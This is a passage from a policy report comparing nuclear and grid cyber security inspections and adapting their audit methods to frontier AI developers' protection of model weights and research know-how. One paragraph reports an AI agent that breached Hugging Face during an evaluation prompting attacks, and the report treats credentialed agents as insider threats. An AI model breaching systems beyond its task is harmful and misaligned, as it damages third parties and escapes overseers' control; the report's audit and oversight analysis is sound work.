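Between the NRC's visits, operators must also train for attacks. They currently hold four tactical drills a year, and each guard takes part in a full mock attack every year.

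There is no compulsory equivalent for the plant's computers, where the operator decides whether to stage an attack at all. (Some financial regulators do require simulated attacks on live systems.)

### What the NRC wants to change

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its security rules to remove unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The result is NRC (2026), a proposed rule that the agency published in June 2026 and opened to comments until 27 July. It would save the industry and the NRC between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, by the agency's estimate. The main changes for power plants would be:

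| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of protection | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the operator shows it needs |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Every year | Every three years |
| Review of the security programme | Every 24 months | At intervals that depend on risk |
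| Audits of the operator's screening of staff | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
| Audits of contractors' and vendors' screening | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Reports of cyber incidents | Under their own rule | Under the general safety and security rules |

Replacing "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in the security rules is probably the least important change, although it sounds the most alarming. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 2016 that "high assurance" in security rules meant the same as "reasonable assurance" in safety rules. Inspectors already read it that way, and neither phrase was ever something they could test a plant against.

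The NRC also intends to cut about 19 per cent of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 to focus on safety and security rather than what it calls general cyber hygiene. Only one plant based its plan on that guide, so the immediate effect on existing plants could be small unless the industry makes similar cuts to its own template.

Replacing numbers with judgement is a bigger change. An inspector can check in minutes whether a plant has ten armed responders, but it is much harder to judge whether ten is enough. The NRC has a decent argument for the change, because having ten was never proof that the guards would win, and a small modern reactor may need a different number. However, the proposal would require inspectors to use more judgement just after the agency's inspector general found that they lacked clear guidance on how to judge the controls they already inspect.

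Fewer mock attacks would also produce less evidence. The NRC responds that existing plants have mature training programmes and would still hold a full exercise every year, even if each guard takes part less often. It asked for comments on whether new operators without that history should get the same relief.

### The leaver rule on the grid

The electricity system gets closer to an executable procedure. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes the mandatory standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Six regional organisations carry out the audits. The cyber standards are labelled CIP, for critical infrastructure protection.

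CIP-004-7, the standard on staff, gives a company 24 hours after a termination to finish removing the person's unescorted physical access and interactive remote access (Part 5.1, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 5.1*). According to a note, removing access may differ from deleting the account, so a company could, for example, block a leaver's remote connection at once and delete the account later.

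Part 6.3 covers information about the grid's control systems that would help an attacker, which NERC calls BCSI. The company must "remove the individual's ability to use provisioned access to BCSI" by the end of the next calendar day, according to myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 6.3*. The requirement specifies the action, what it applies to and the deadline, all of which the nuclear rule leaves to each operator.

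Each requirement comes with a *measure*, which gives examples of acceptable evidence. For Part 6.3, these are dated records showing that the company removed the access in time. Companies can use the measure to decide what evidence to keep, but they can also prove compliance in other ways.

NERC then publishes an audit worksheet for each standard. The company uses it to explain how it complies and to list its evidence, and the auditor uses it to record what they reviewed. The worksheet also lists what the auditor should verify, generally that the company has a documented process and followed it. These checks cover the first three of the four questions about a control, but not whether the control would stop an attacker.

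The evidence request is the most useful layer for writing procedures. Regional auditors used to send companies their own evidence requests, which was inconvenient for companies operating in several regions. Auditors now share a spreadsheet called the CIP Evidence Request Tool. *CIP Evidence Request Tool v10.0 Released* (Weishaar, 2026) dates the current version to 6 February 2026, and NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) explains how to use it.

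The spreadsheet divides the work into two levels. At Level 1, the company hands over its policies and fills in tabs listing everything the auditors might want to sample, with one row for each person, device, building or purchase. The auditors decide how many rows to examine and which ones, then ask for proof about each at Level 2. A Level 2 request for the rule on protected information, from NERC's *CIP Evidence Request Tool Release Notes v8.1* (2023), begins, "For each terminated individual in Sample Set Personnel-L2-06, provide evidence".

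Suppose that 60 people (another invented number) left a utility during the audit period. The utility lists all 60 in the personnel tab. The auditors pick some of them, and for each one the utility has to produce the date the person left and the date their access ended. If access ended later than the day after the person left, the utility has broken the rule for that person. Two auditors given the same records would almost certainly agree on whether it had.

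Auditors take the sample size from a separate document, NERC's Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Manual. This way they can use one method for every standard and don't have to invent a sample size in front of the company.

Under the user guide, auditors can request evidence for particular dates or a range of dates. If they leave the date field blank and the request doesn't specify dates elsewhere, the company must submit evidence for the whole monitoring period. Auditors use this evidence to establish operating effectiveness.

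The company fills in the tabs itself, so the auditor still has to compare the personnel tab with payroll. The guide's section on the quality of evidence covers only letterhead, structure, approvals and change history, which all concern whether a document looks official. It doesn't address whether the document came straight from a live system.

### Grades and penalties

NERC grades each requirement and each violation separately. The *violation risk factor* (lower, medium or high) reflects how much harm breaking the requirement could cause. The *violation severity level* (lower, moderate, high or severe) reflects how badly a company broke it. FERC approves both sets of grades with the standard, so companies know them in advance.

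For the 24-hour rule, severity depends on the number of leavers missed. Failing to start removing access for one leaver is moderate, for two is high, and for three or more is severe. Auditors can apply this scale without argument, but it is rather crude. Missing three departing receptionists is rated as more severe than missing one departing network engineer, and a large utility has many more chances to miss somebody than a small one.

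The regional body sets the penalty based on these grades, the actual risk to the grid, how long the violation lasted, the company's record, and whether the company reported the violation itself. Federal law allows fines of more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but most minor cases end without a fine.

In one published case, NERC announced in February 2018 that a utility had agreed to pay $2.7 million for breaking two requirements on protecting and controlling access to information about its critical systems. NERC withheld the utility's name, but the press later identified it as Pacific Gas and Electric in California.

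A contractor had copied the utility's data onto its own network, where the utility could no longer see or control it. Part of the data was then accessible online without a password for 70 days. The exposed records covered more than 30,000 of the utility's assets and included the network addresses and names of servers that mattered to the grid. An outside security researcher found the data and warned about it, and the utility reported itself. The regional body concluded that the violations posed a serious risk because an attacker could have used the records to plan an intrusion.

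Neither the utility's controls nor a scheduled audit caught this. Even a perfect sample of departed workers would not have helped, because the contractor had not left. The fine came after the data had been public for more than two months, and no penalty could undo any copying.

### Time spent on paperwork

The NRC's inspector general audited the cyber inspection programme to see whether it was robust and able to adapt, and concluded that it was, but most of the report is about inefficiency.

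Much of the trouble comes from requests for information. The NRC often asks operators for documents it already has, including the security plan it approved. Inspectors do need to be sure they have the latest version, as the NRC Office of the Inspector General acknowledged, but the guidance doesn't tell them to check the agency's files first. Nine of the 11 operators who answered a survey said the first request included unnecessary or redundant material. The sample is small and operators have an interest in lighter inspections, but the inspectors complained as well.

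The agency's own records are stronger evidence. Of 109 first requests, 64 per cent went out later than the standard 120 days before the visit. Operators should have had 36 days to answer, but 46 per cent of the requests gave them less. Thirteen allowed 20 days or fewer, some as few as eight. The third request usually arrives on a Friday that many plant employees have off, with answers due the following Monday. When one team sent it on a Wednesday instead, before a 2025 inspection at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the staff felt better prepared and the inspectors could concentrate on the riskiest areas.

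The hours are uncertain too. The NRC's time records showed 14 hours for one inspection that was expected to take 70, and an inspector had charged 29 hours to the wrong code. An agency needs more accurate timesheets to measure how much of its effort goes to paperwork.

### Two readings of the same control

A more serious problem for anyone copying the nuclear system is that inspectors and operators disagree about what the controls require. From January 2022 to September 2025, inspectors recorded 339 deficiencies, roughly three per inspection, across 73 different controls. Some operators blamed unclear guidance and inspectors' personal interpretations. Operators have an interest in saying so, but the inspector general's staff also watched the inspection at Beaver Valley and saw the two sides repeatedly discuss how to evaluate particular controls.

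The cause is the gap between the list of controls and the inspection procedure. Neither template explains in detail how far an operator must go in implementing a control, or how to evaluate it. The NRC never wrote that guidance. Operators learned what the agency expected from unrecorded conversations during inspections and at conferences. Inspectors wanted more worked examples of past decisions, but the agency had not updated its published examples of minor issues since November 2023 and planned to abolish the document.

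The Issues Forum is supposed to keep judgements consistent, and comparing findings across plants is a good idea. But the inspection procedure doesn't explain how the forum can change a finding, so an operator may see a violation reduced or dropped without learning why. The NRC invites about 80 people, but few inspectors attend. Only four inspectors whose attendance was optional came to the forum on Beaver Valley.

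Inspectors' experience can't fill the gap either, since eight of the NRC's 24 qualified cyber inspectors have less than a year of it. The NRC's contract with the outside specialists includes quarterly training sessions, but scheduling problems had kept the agency from requesting any. The inspector general recommended written guidance on how to implement each control, interpret the requirements and evaluate effectiveness, so the NRC still had much of the audit procedure to write seventeen years after the rule.

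### Slow revision and missing requirements

Both systems change slowly. The nuclear industry petitioned the NRC in June 2014 to narrow the cyber rule, and the agency rejected the petition in August 2021 (NRC 2021). Inspections were also slow to arrive. The NRC first checked interim milestones, then inspected the full programmes between 2017 and 2021, and made cyber inspections routine only in 2022.

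The grid's standards have had trouble with virtualisation, the use of software to make one physical computer behave like several. FERC opened an inquiry into it in 2020, when the technology was already ordinary. NERC submitted revised standards in July 2024, and FERC approved them in March 2026 (FERC, 2026). They include CIP-004-8, which will replace the current standard on staff. The revised standards become mandatory in 2028, though companies may adopt them earlier (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026). In the eight years from the inquiry to 2028, an AI developer could replace most of its computing equipment.

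Some of the delay allows for careful drafting. NERC's revision would have let a company exempt itself from certain requirements its equipment couldn't meet, choose its own substitute protection, and report nothing. Under the existing system, a company has to apply for such an exception. FERC approved the new wording but ordered NERC to write criteria for using it, make companies report when they use it, and send FERC anonymised totals every year. Without those reports, an auditor would have had to find the exceptions one at a time.

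A standard can also be out of date from the start. In 2019 GAO compared the CIP standards with the Cybersecurity Framework, the US standards agency's general guidance, and found that the standards didn't fully address it. GAO also objected to how FERC had decided which facilities must meet the full set of requirements. The analysis behind the threshold had not considered a coordinated attack on many smaller sites in different places, so a utility could pass every audit and still be vulnerable to one.

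### Whether any of it prevents breaches

There is little public evidence that complying with either set of rules makes a breach less likely, though it plausibly does. Attackers do use access that was never taken away from former employees, and a utility that removes it within a day of their leaving closes that route. A utility is more likely to do this if it expects auditors to ask for the dates.

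The available figures don't show whether inspections make nuclear plants safer. Cyber findings have fallen since 2022, which might mean that plants are safer. It might also mean that operators have learned what inspectors look for, or that inspectors look at less, since the NRC cut inspections to the minimum in July 2025. The inspector general noted that new problems continue to emerge at every site. The inspector general's favourable verdict on the programme doesn't show that plants are safer either, because it defined a robust programme as one with qualified inspectors, efficient processes and enough resources, and a programme could have all three without making any plant harder to attack.

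Incidents are also hard to count. No nuclear operator has ever filed a notice under the NRC's special rule for cyber incidents, but operators have reported incidents through the general safety and security reports instead. Detailed findings from nuclear security inspections are mostly secret. NERC stopped publishing the details of individual grid cyber violations in 2020 for fear of helping attackers, so outside researchers can no longer compare a utility's audit record with what later happened to it.

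## Which of these methods carry over to AI developers

Inspection methods from nuclear power and the grid depend on facilities changing slowly. A nuclear inspector who returns to a plant after three years will find most of the same pumps in the same rooms. The methods also depend on four other conditions that a frontier developer meets only in part.

| Condition | Why inspectors need it | At a frontier developer |
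|---|---|---|
| Stable equipment | Today's check still describes the site at the next visit | Code and clusters of AI chips can change every week |
| A known list of assets | Auditors need a list to sample from | Possible for machines and weight files, but not for research know-how |
| An agreed threat | Both sides know how strong the defences must be | RAND's attacker classes are available, but no US law tells developers which one to plan for |
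| Enough sites to compare | Inspectors can spot an unusual site and treat similar cases alike | A handful of companies, each with its own systems |
| Power to demand access | The company can't refuse an awkward request | Mostly contracts and voluntary promises |

An auditor can work around most of these gaps by changing the method, but cannot work around a lack of access. The NRC can suspend a plant's licence, while the White House Accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

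The small number of frontier AI developers also helps. The health department's HIPAA rules cover more than a million organisations, far too many for it to visit. Mitch and colleagues point out that an overseer with only a handful of developers could deal with each one directly and adapt its methods to each.

### Inside the developer's network

Hardly anyone at a power plant needs to alter the software that shuts down the reactor, but many researchers at an AI developer need the weights every day to run experiments and retrain the model. An auditor therefore can't treat access as a fault in itself, and would learn more by testing whether a researcher who can run the model can also copy the weights off the developer's systems.

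Developers also train models in data centres they rent from cloud companies. The cloud company controls physical access, the lowest layers of software and the technicians who replace failed drives. An auditor hired by the developer has no right to inspect any of this unless the rental contract allows it.

The landlord's own certificates only partly fill the gap. The US programme FedRAMP, for example, authorises cloud services for federal agencies, but Mitch and colleagues explain that developers can offer models to agencies through an authorised cloud without applying the full set of controls to their own development systems. A procedure for a rented site should therefore state which company operates each control, and the auditor should check most closely where responsibility passes from one company to the other. For instance, a failed drive that holds weights has to be destroyed, and each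 company may assume that the other does it.

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a command line, are a newer difficulty. Developers give them working credentials on internal systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Since OpenAI had told the agent to attack something, this is poor evidence that agents will attack their developers unprompted. But the attack did reach another company's systems, so an auditor should treat any agent with credentials as a possible insider threat.

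The leaver rule, as written, doesn't work for agents. An agent has no last day of employment, so an auditor who samples departures from payroll will miss every agent. The auditor can instead sample ended sessions from the agent session log and check whether their credentials still work. Each session also needs a named employee responsible for it, so that the auditor has someone to interview.

### Worksheets

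The grid's worksheets and two-level evidence requests carry over if auditors stop relying on lists prepared in advance. For example, a developer might start 2,000 training jobs a week (an invented number), each with its own temporary machine account. If the auditors request a list of accounts eight weeks before their visit, as the NRC does for devices, the developer will have created another 16,000 accounts by the time they arrive, and most of those on the list will be gone.

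The auditors should sample from logs instead. While they watch, an administrator can search the logs for every machine account that could read the weights at any time since the last audit. That list stays valid even if the developer has since rebuilt the whole cluster. The log must be complete, which the auditors can test by having someone create a few accounts and checking that they all appear.

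Worksheets also need requirements that specify something to look for. Mitch and colleagues give an example of an outcome-based standard that requires a developer to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, stealing or tampering with its weights. That may be the right goal, but no document a company could attach to a worksheet would show that it had been met.

### Performance indicators and graded findings

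Performance indicators carry over in a smaller role. In the government-run regime that Mitch and colleagues outline, developers would report every quarter on measures such as how long they take to detect and respond to incidents. But a company can measure these times only for the intrusions it notices. A developer could report an excellent average because it caught forty clumsy attempts within minutes, even if it missed the one serious theft.

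An auditor can correct for this by staging harmless intrusions on unannounced dates and counting how many the company detects. Late removals of access are also a good indicator, because the auditor can tell from payroll records how many removals there should have been. Comparing a company with its own earlier results would usually be safer than comparing it with its competitors, because there are so few developers and they may not count incidents in the same way.

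Auditors of AI developers can grade their findings, but they can't calculate the grades as the NRC does. Nobody has a model for the theft of weights comparable to the NRC's core-damage model, and RAND's feasibility scores are expert opinion. An auditor can still agree on a scale with the company in advance, based on which class of attacker a weakness would let in and whether there is another safeguard behind it.

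### A defined threat

An official description of the attacker carries over well because it doesn't depend on the developer's equipment staying the same. A foreign intelligence service's budget changes much more slowly than a developer's network. The description also settles arguments that would otherwise recur at every audit, such as whether a company needs to defend against bribed technicians.

RAND's five attacker classes are a workable first draft. Somebody other than the developer should choose which class the audit uses, because the developer can choose a weak one. A government is the obvious candidate, since it may know about a foreign intelligence service's recent methods when neither the developer nor a private auditor does.

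The threat description would need an addition for AI agents, because an agent already inside the network may need few resources and little skill to do damage. The description should specify which credentials the agent is assumed to hold, how many copies are running, and whether an outsider is giving it instructions.

### Research know-how

Even a complete inventory of machines and files would miss some of what a thief would want. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's work on weights to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. They report that the computing a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company using two-year-old methods would need about eight times as much computing for the same result.

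These techniques exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for attackers to get at them. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence work and lapses by staff as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. This makes an attacker's budget a weaker guide to the protection a company needs, because an amateur who can't break good encryption can still attend a conference talk that reveals too much.

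The report defines five security levels for know-how, which build on those for weights. A company could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how, so an auditor should report the two separately. The levels describe what a company would probably need to protect a particular technique from a particular attacker, so someone has to name both before an audit can begin.

The main safeguard is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, staff and systems so that few people know a whole technique. An auditor can check the divisions without a list of the secrets. For a given project, the auditor could compare the list of approved members with the people who can open its code, documents and chat channels, or who receive its meeting invitations. If a researcher moved to another team in March but still received the project's weekly results in June, the auditor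 would record that as a finding.

An auditor might learn more by interviewing a few people outside the project about what they know of it, though the questions themselves could reveal sensitive information. None of these methods can show that a secret stayed inside its compartment, and auditors should state this in any report on know-how.

### Three ways to organise the checks

Most of these methods need somebody to write the requirements and somebody to run the checks. Mitch and colleagues divide that work differently in each of their three regimes:

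| Regime | Who writes the requirements | Who runs the checks | Why a developer would comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | An institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | The institute's inspectors, with government hackers testing some developers | Fines, and suspension of training or deployment |
| Authorisation for federal use | A new AI office within FedRAMP | An accredited assessor chosen by the developer | Access to federal customers |
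| Industry certification | A committee of a consortium that developers join | Outside auditors accredited by the consortium | Reputation, and fear of public decertification |

Mitch and colleagues rate the security each regime would achieve as high, medium and medium-low respectively. They acknowledge that there is too little public data on how secure regulated organisations are to draw firm conclusions about which approach works best, so the ratings are predictions based on each regime's design. The reasoning is plausible, since a voluntary scheme with overly strict requirements will lose its members. But, as they point out, an industry body might also know better which measures are worth the money.

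Under the federal scheme, a model that handles secret intelligence would need the equivalent of SL5, the highest security level. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach it. An agency that badly wanted such a model would be tempted to bypass the scheme. Some agencies have already used uncertified providers for ordinary cloud services when FedRAMP was slow to authorise new ones.

Both government-led regimes would draw on technical standards for AI security that NIST, the US standards agency, had not yet finished. Any regime would still need audit procedures, and it makes sense to write one set that an inspector, a hired assessor or a consortium's auditor could all use.

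### Public or private auditors

The case for public auditors is strongest where a failure would hurt outsiders and the evidence is sensitive. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 study of nine audit regimes by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, found that governments tend to do more of the auditing in industries with those features, especially when a few companies dominate the market. In nuclear cyber security, public inspectors judge the evidence. Private auditors do most of the work on company accounts and radio devices, where there is much more to check and a failure would do less harm.

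For AI, though, the study recommends public auditors mainly for the most sensitive model tests. It would leave security audits largely to private firms, on the grounds that these audits are more standardised than model tests and already mature in other industries. The firms would work under public oversight, with accreditation for auditors and penalties for poor work.

This is convincing for ordinary corporate security, such as whether staff use multifactor login, but much less so for defence against intelligence services. Elsewhere in the paper, Stein and colleagues describe security audit methods for AI as unstandardised and the information involved as sensitive. They also make an exception for "certain kinds of security audits". By their own criteria, an audit of whether a foreign state could steal a frontier model looks a lot like the nuclear case.

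The study also did not measure how well any of the regimes worked. It shows who audits, which may reflect history and politics as much as good design. Some of its measures are rough. For example, it gauged public concern about an industry's risks by counting Google News results.

The practical argument for private auditors is that governments struggle to hire enough people. Stein and colleagues estimate very roughly that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff, though that figure includes staff for testing models. Even the NRC is short of experienced cyber inspectors. Private firms can recruit faster and pay more, but a firm that the developer selects has a reason to be lenient.

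Public auditors can also be too close to industry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, has worked with developers on a voluntary basis. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that its evaluations, however rigorous, are "not independent of industry influence". A government tester that needs a company's consent depends on that company much as a private auditor does.

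Several proposals in Washington rely on private auditors. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have required large developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have checked each company against its own published safety plan, a weakness the Accord shares. That draft developed into the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill Anthropic has circulated, under which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer.

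Dividing the work by attacker probably makes the most sense. Private auditors could check the measures up to SL3, which are mostly demanding versions of good corporate practice. Government testers, who know how intelligence services operate, could take on SL4 and above. The National Security Agency and the government's cyber security agency, CISA, already test defence contractors' networks for free.

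### Inspectors who stay

Resident inspectors may be the nuclear method best suited to AI developers, as long as a law or contract lets them in. The results of a visit go out of date sooner when a company's systems change quickly, which makes it more useful to have someone there all the time. The small number of companies makes this affordable, since two residents at each of six developers would be twelve people.

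A resident at an AI developer would see less by walking around, so the job would be to sit in on design reviews, read the access logs and notice when a team sets up a new cluster outside the weight enclave. The resident's own account should not be able to read the weights, because that would add another way to steal them.

Congress is considering something similar. On 19 November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the House released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Coincidentally, Mitch and colleagues also called their hypothetical government regime SAFE-AI. A discussion draft of the bill followed within about two weeks. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test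 models before the companies deploy them internally or publicly (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The rival FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

Like resident inspectors, these evaluators would work inside the company, but as Hashim and colleagues describe them, they would test its models and not how it operates. They could establish that a new model can help make a pathogen without learning how many people can copy the model. Their work would still overlap with security in one place, because a model that the company deploys internally may be the next agent with credentials on its network. Requiring the same evaluators to inspect the company's security would be a fairly small change to the bill.

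The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that independent evaluators inside companies should have "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That access would not suit a security inspector, who needs to read the security team's logs and incident records every day. Few employees can read those, though many research employees can use the weights, which an inspector doesn't need to do.

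## Choosing a requirement and making its wording testable

Before a resident inspector or a hired firm can audit a developer, someone has to choose the requirements to check it against. These could come from a draft standard for SL5, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or the developer's own published framework. Each contains some sentences that an auditor could test as written and many that need rewriting first.

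### The available texts

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out the most exact requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head contributed, though contributors did not necessarily endorse everything in it. The standard is voluntary and still an early draft. The online edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), dated June, is version 0.1.

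The EU's Code has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety and security part. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

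The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the security requirements and applies only to the most advanced models. The requirements stop applying to a model once any openly downloadable model surpasses it, so an auditor first has to check which of a company's models are still covered. The chapter requires independent outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which leaves the company to judge its own expertise.

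*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, found that 12 companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025 and that 11 of the policies covered the security of model weights. Under California's SB 53, even a vague sentence in such a policy may have legal force.

Here is what some of these texts require on who may use or reach the weights:

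| Text | Requirement | What an auditor could check now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard | "At least one SenL-5 custodian must participate in dual authorization for weight operations" | Whether a custodian was one of the two people who approved a logged operation | A list of the operations that need two approvals |
| EU Code | "explicitly authorising only required software and persons for access to model parameters" | Whether the company has a list, and whether it reviewed the list in the past six months | A rule for deciding who is "required" |
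| Microsoft, for high-risk models | Limits on access "other than for core research and for safety and security teams" | Whether each person with access belongs to one of those teams | A definition of core research |
| Meta, for high-risk models | "Access is limited to a core research team" | Very little | The team's members, or at least its size |

(SenL-5 is the highest of five clearance tiers that the task force designed for companies' own staff.)

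The SL5 sentence is the most useful because an auditor could use a single log entry to show that a company had broken it. Meta's wording gets weaker as the danger rises. For high-risk models, Meta promises protections "to prevent hacking or exfiltration". For critical-risk models, it limits access to a few experts but promises the protections only as far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

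### References to RAND's levels

Several developers cite RAND's security levels, but these are less exact than they sound. In the version METR compared, Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, SL3 for one that accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that automates it. But it wrote that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together, and that it expected the concrete measures at each level to "evolve substantially".

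The same security level number can mean different things in different frameworks. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has its own "Security level 2", at which even a state-sponsored group would be highly unlikely to obtain the model weights. RAND's SL2 covers only professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks. An auditor who writes "level 2" in a requirement therefore has to name the framework.

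Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to unilaterally. Previously, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. An auditor who tested Anthropic against SL4 would therefore be testing it against a standard it recommends for the industry but hasn't promised to meet.

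The improvements Anthropic does plan are harder to test. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The public version omits the list, though all full-time employees can read the unredacted version. An auditor would need the list and a numerical threshold, because two-thirds and nine-tenths are both strong majorities. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that when Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition has a date, but no outsider could tell whether Anthropic had met it.

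Some of Anthropic's most testable wording is from 2024, though it was never binding. A list of planned controls on the policy's history page (Anthropic, 2026) includes temporary access to weights, granted only after a prompt on a hardware device, a written justification and an employee's approval. An auditor could pick twenty grants of access and check each for all three.

### Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements

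A *prescriptive* requirement specifies what the company must do. For example, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on every network link between sites. An auditor can check this by counting the devices and reading their labels, and a second auditor would almost certainly agree with the result. However, this check doesn't show whether a spy could get through the devices.

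*Outcome-based* requirements specify a result and leave the method to the company. xAI, for instance, described its security as sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. To test such a claim, the auditor has to attack the system or make an argument about what would happen if somebody did. If the attack fails, the defences may be good, or the tester may be less skilled than a real thief. This kind of audit takes much more work than counting devices, but it tests more directly whether the security works.

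Under a *risk-informed* requirement, the company assesses its risks and then chooses safeguards to match. The EU Code requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, stating which attackers its defences should stop, based on its models' current and expected capabilities. An auditor has to judge the company's risk assessment before checking any safeguard. Anthropic's recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for their safety raises the same difficulty, and Anthropic acknowledges that one party's view of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's".

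Each entry in the Code's security appendix pairs an objective with a listed measure, and the Security Goal determines how strong the protection must be. A signatory may replace most of the listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, provided it explains the substitutions in a report to the EU's AI Office. So an auditor can't fail a company just because a listed measure is absent. The auditor has to read the explanation and decide whether the substitute achieves the objective.

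Prescriptive wording is probably best where the defence against an attack is well understood, as with encryption of stored files. The auditor should also keep an outcome-based requirement for the few results that matter most, such as whether anyone can steal the weights.

### How the SL5 Standard fills in the blanks

NIST SP 800-53 is the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. Many of its controls contain blanks, such as "[Assignment: organization-defined frequency]", which each organisation fills in. An *overlay* is a set of values and extra guidance that adapts the catalogue to a particular use.

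Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard as an overlay, which reproduces NIST's text for each control unchanged and adds guidance for SL5. If they have settled on a value for a blank in NIST's text, they supply it; otherwise the company chooses one. Of the 43 controls, 36 contain at least one blank. The standard supplies values for 19 of these and none for the other 17, although the guidance sometimes narrows the choice.

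| Subject | What the SL5 Standard fixes |
|---|---|
| Rescreening staff | Every 18 months for the lowest clearance tier, shortening to every 13 months for the highest |
| Reviewing how sensitive each job is | Every year, and after significant changes to the job |
| Encryption on links between sites | At least two devices in series, from different suppliers, validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption modules |
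| Actions that need two people's approval | Nothing, beyond an emphasis on weights and the keys that protect them |
| How often to test whether someone could smuggle data out | Nothing |

The values also depend on other documents. A separate framework defines the five clearance tiers, and without it an auditor can't tell who needs rescreening every 13 months. The guidance for ten of the controls, all on purchasing and suppliers, begins by referring the company to another NIST publication, where an auditor would have to find the relevant part and repeat the exercise.

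A company that met all 43 controls would still not reach SL5, because the draft covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. The task force plans to build the complete version on a baseline the Pentagon uses for classified cloud systems.

Other overlays on the SP 800-53 catalogue assume much less danger than the SL5 one. NIST (2026) is drafting an overlay for organisations that use predictive AI, which starts from the controls for systems of "moderate impact". The SL5 threat is an operation comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An auditor who reports that a company "meets SP 800-53" leaves out the most important information, which is the level of danger the controls were chosen for.

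Developers may also reject the design. The SL5 Standard requires a network with no outside connections, and in May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. An auditor who applied the standard to Anthropic now would probably spend weeks confirming an expected failure. Auditing the security level the company claims to have reached would be more useful, and the auditor could take exact values from the SL5 text where they fit.

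### Rewriting an EU measure

To prevent unauthorised access to weights, one entry in the European Commission's chapter requires the developer to keep them "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". The encryption must provide at least 256-bit security, and the keys must be stored securely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds keys inside a computer. A developer that left a backup unencrypted would violate "always" but could argue that encrypting that backup was not "appropriate".

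Six steps make the entry testable:

1. *Split the sentence.* It contains four duties: to encrypt stored weights, to encrypt weights in transit, to use strong enough encryption, and to protect the keys. A company could perform three of them well and leave the keys in a shared folder, and a single verdict would hide this.
2. *Name the asset and the boundary.* "Model parameters" may or may not include checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves partway through training. "Transportation" might begin at the edge of a chip, a server or a building.
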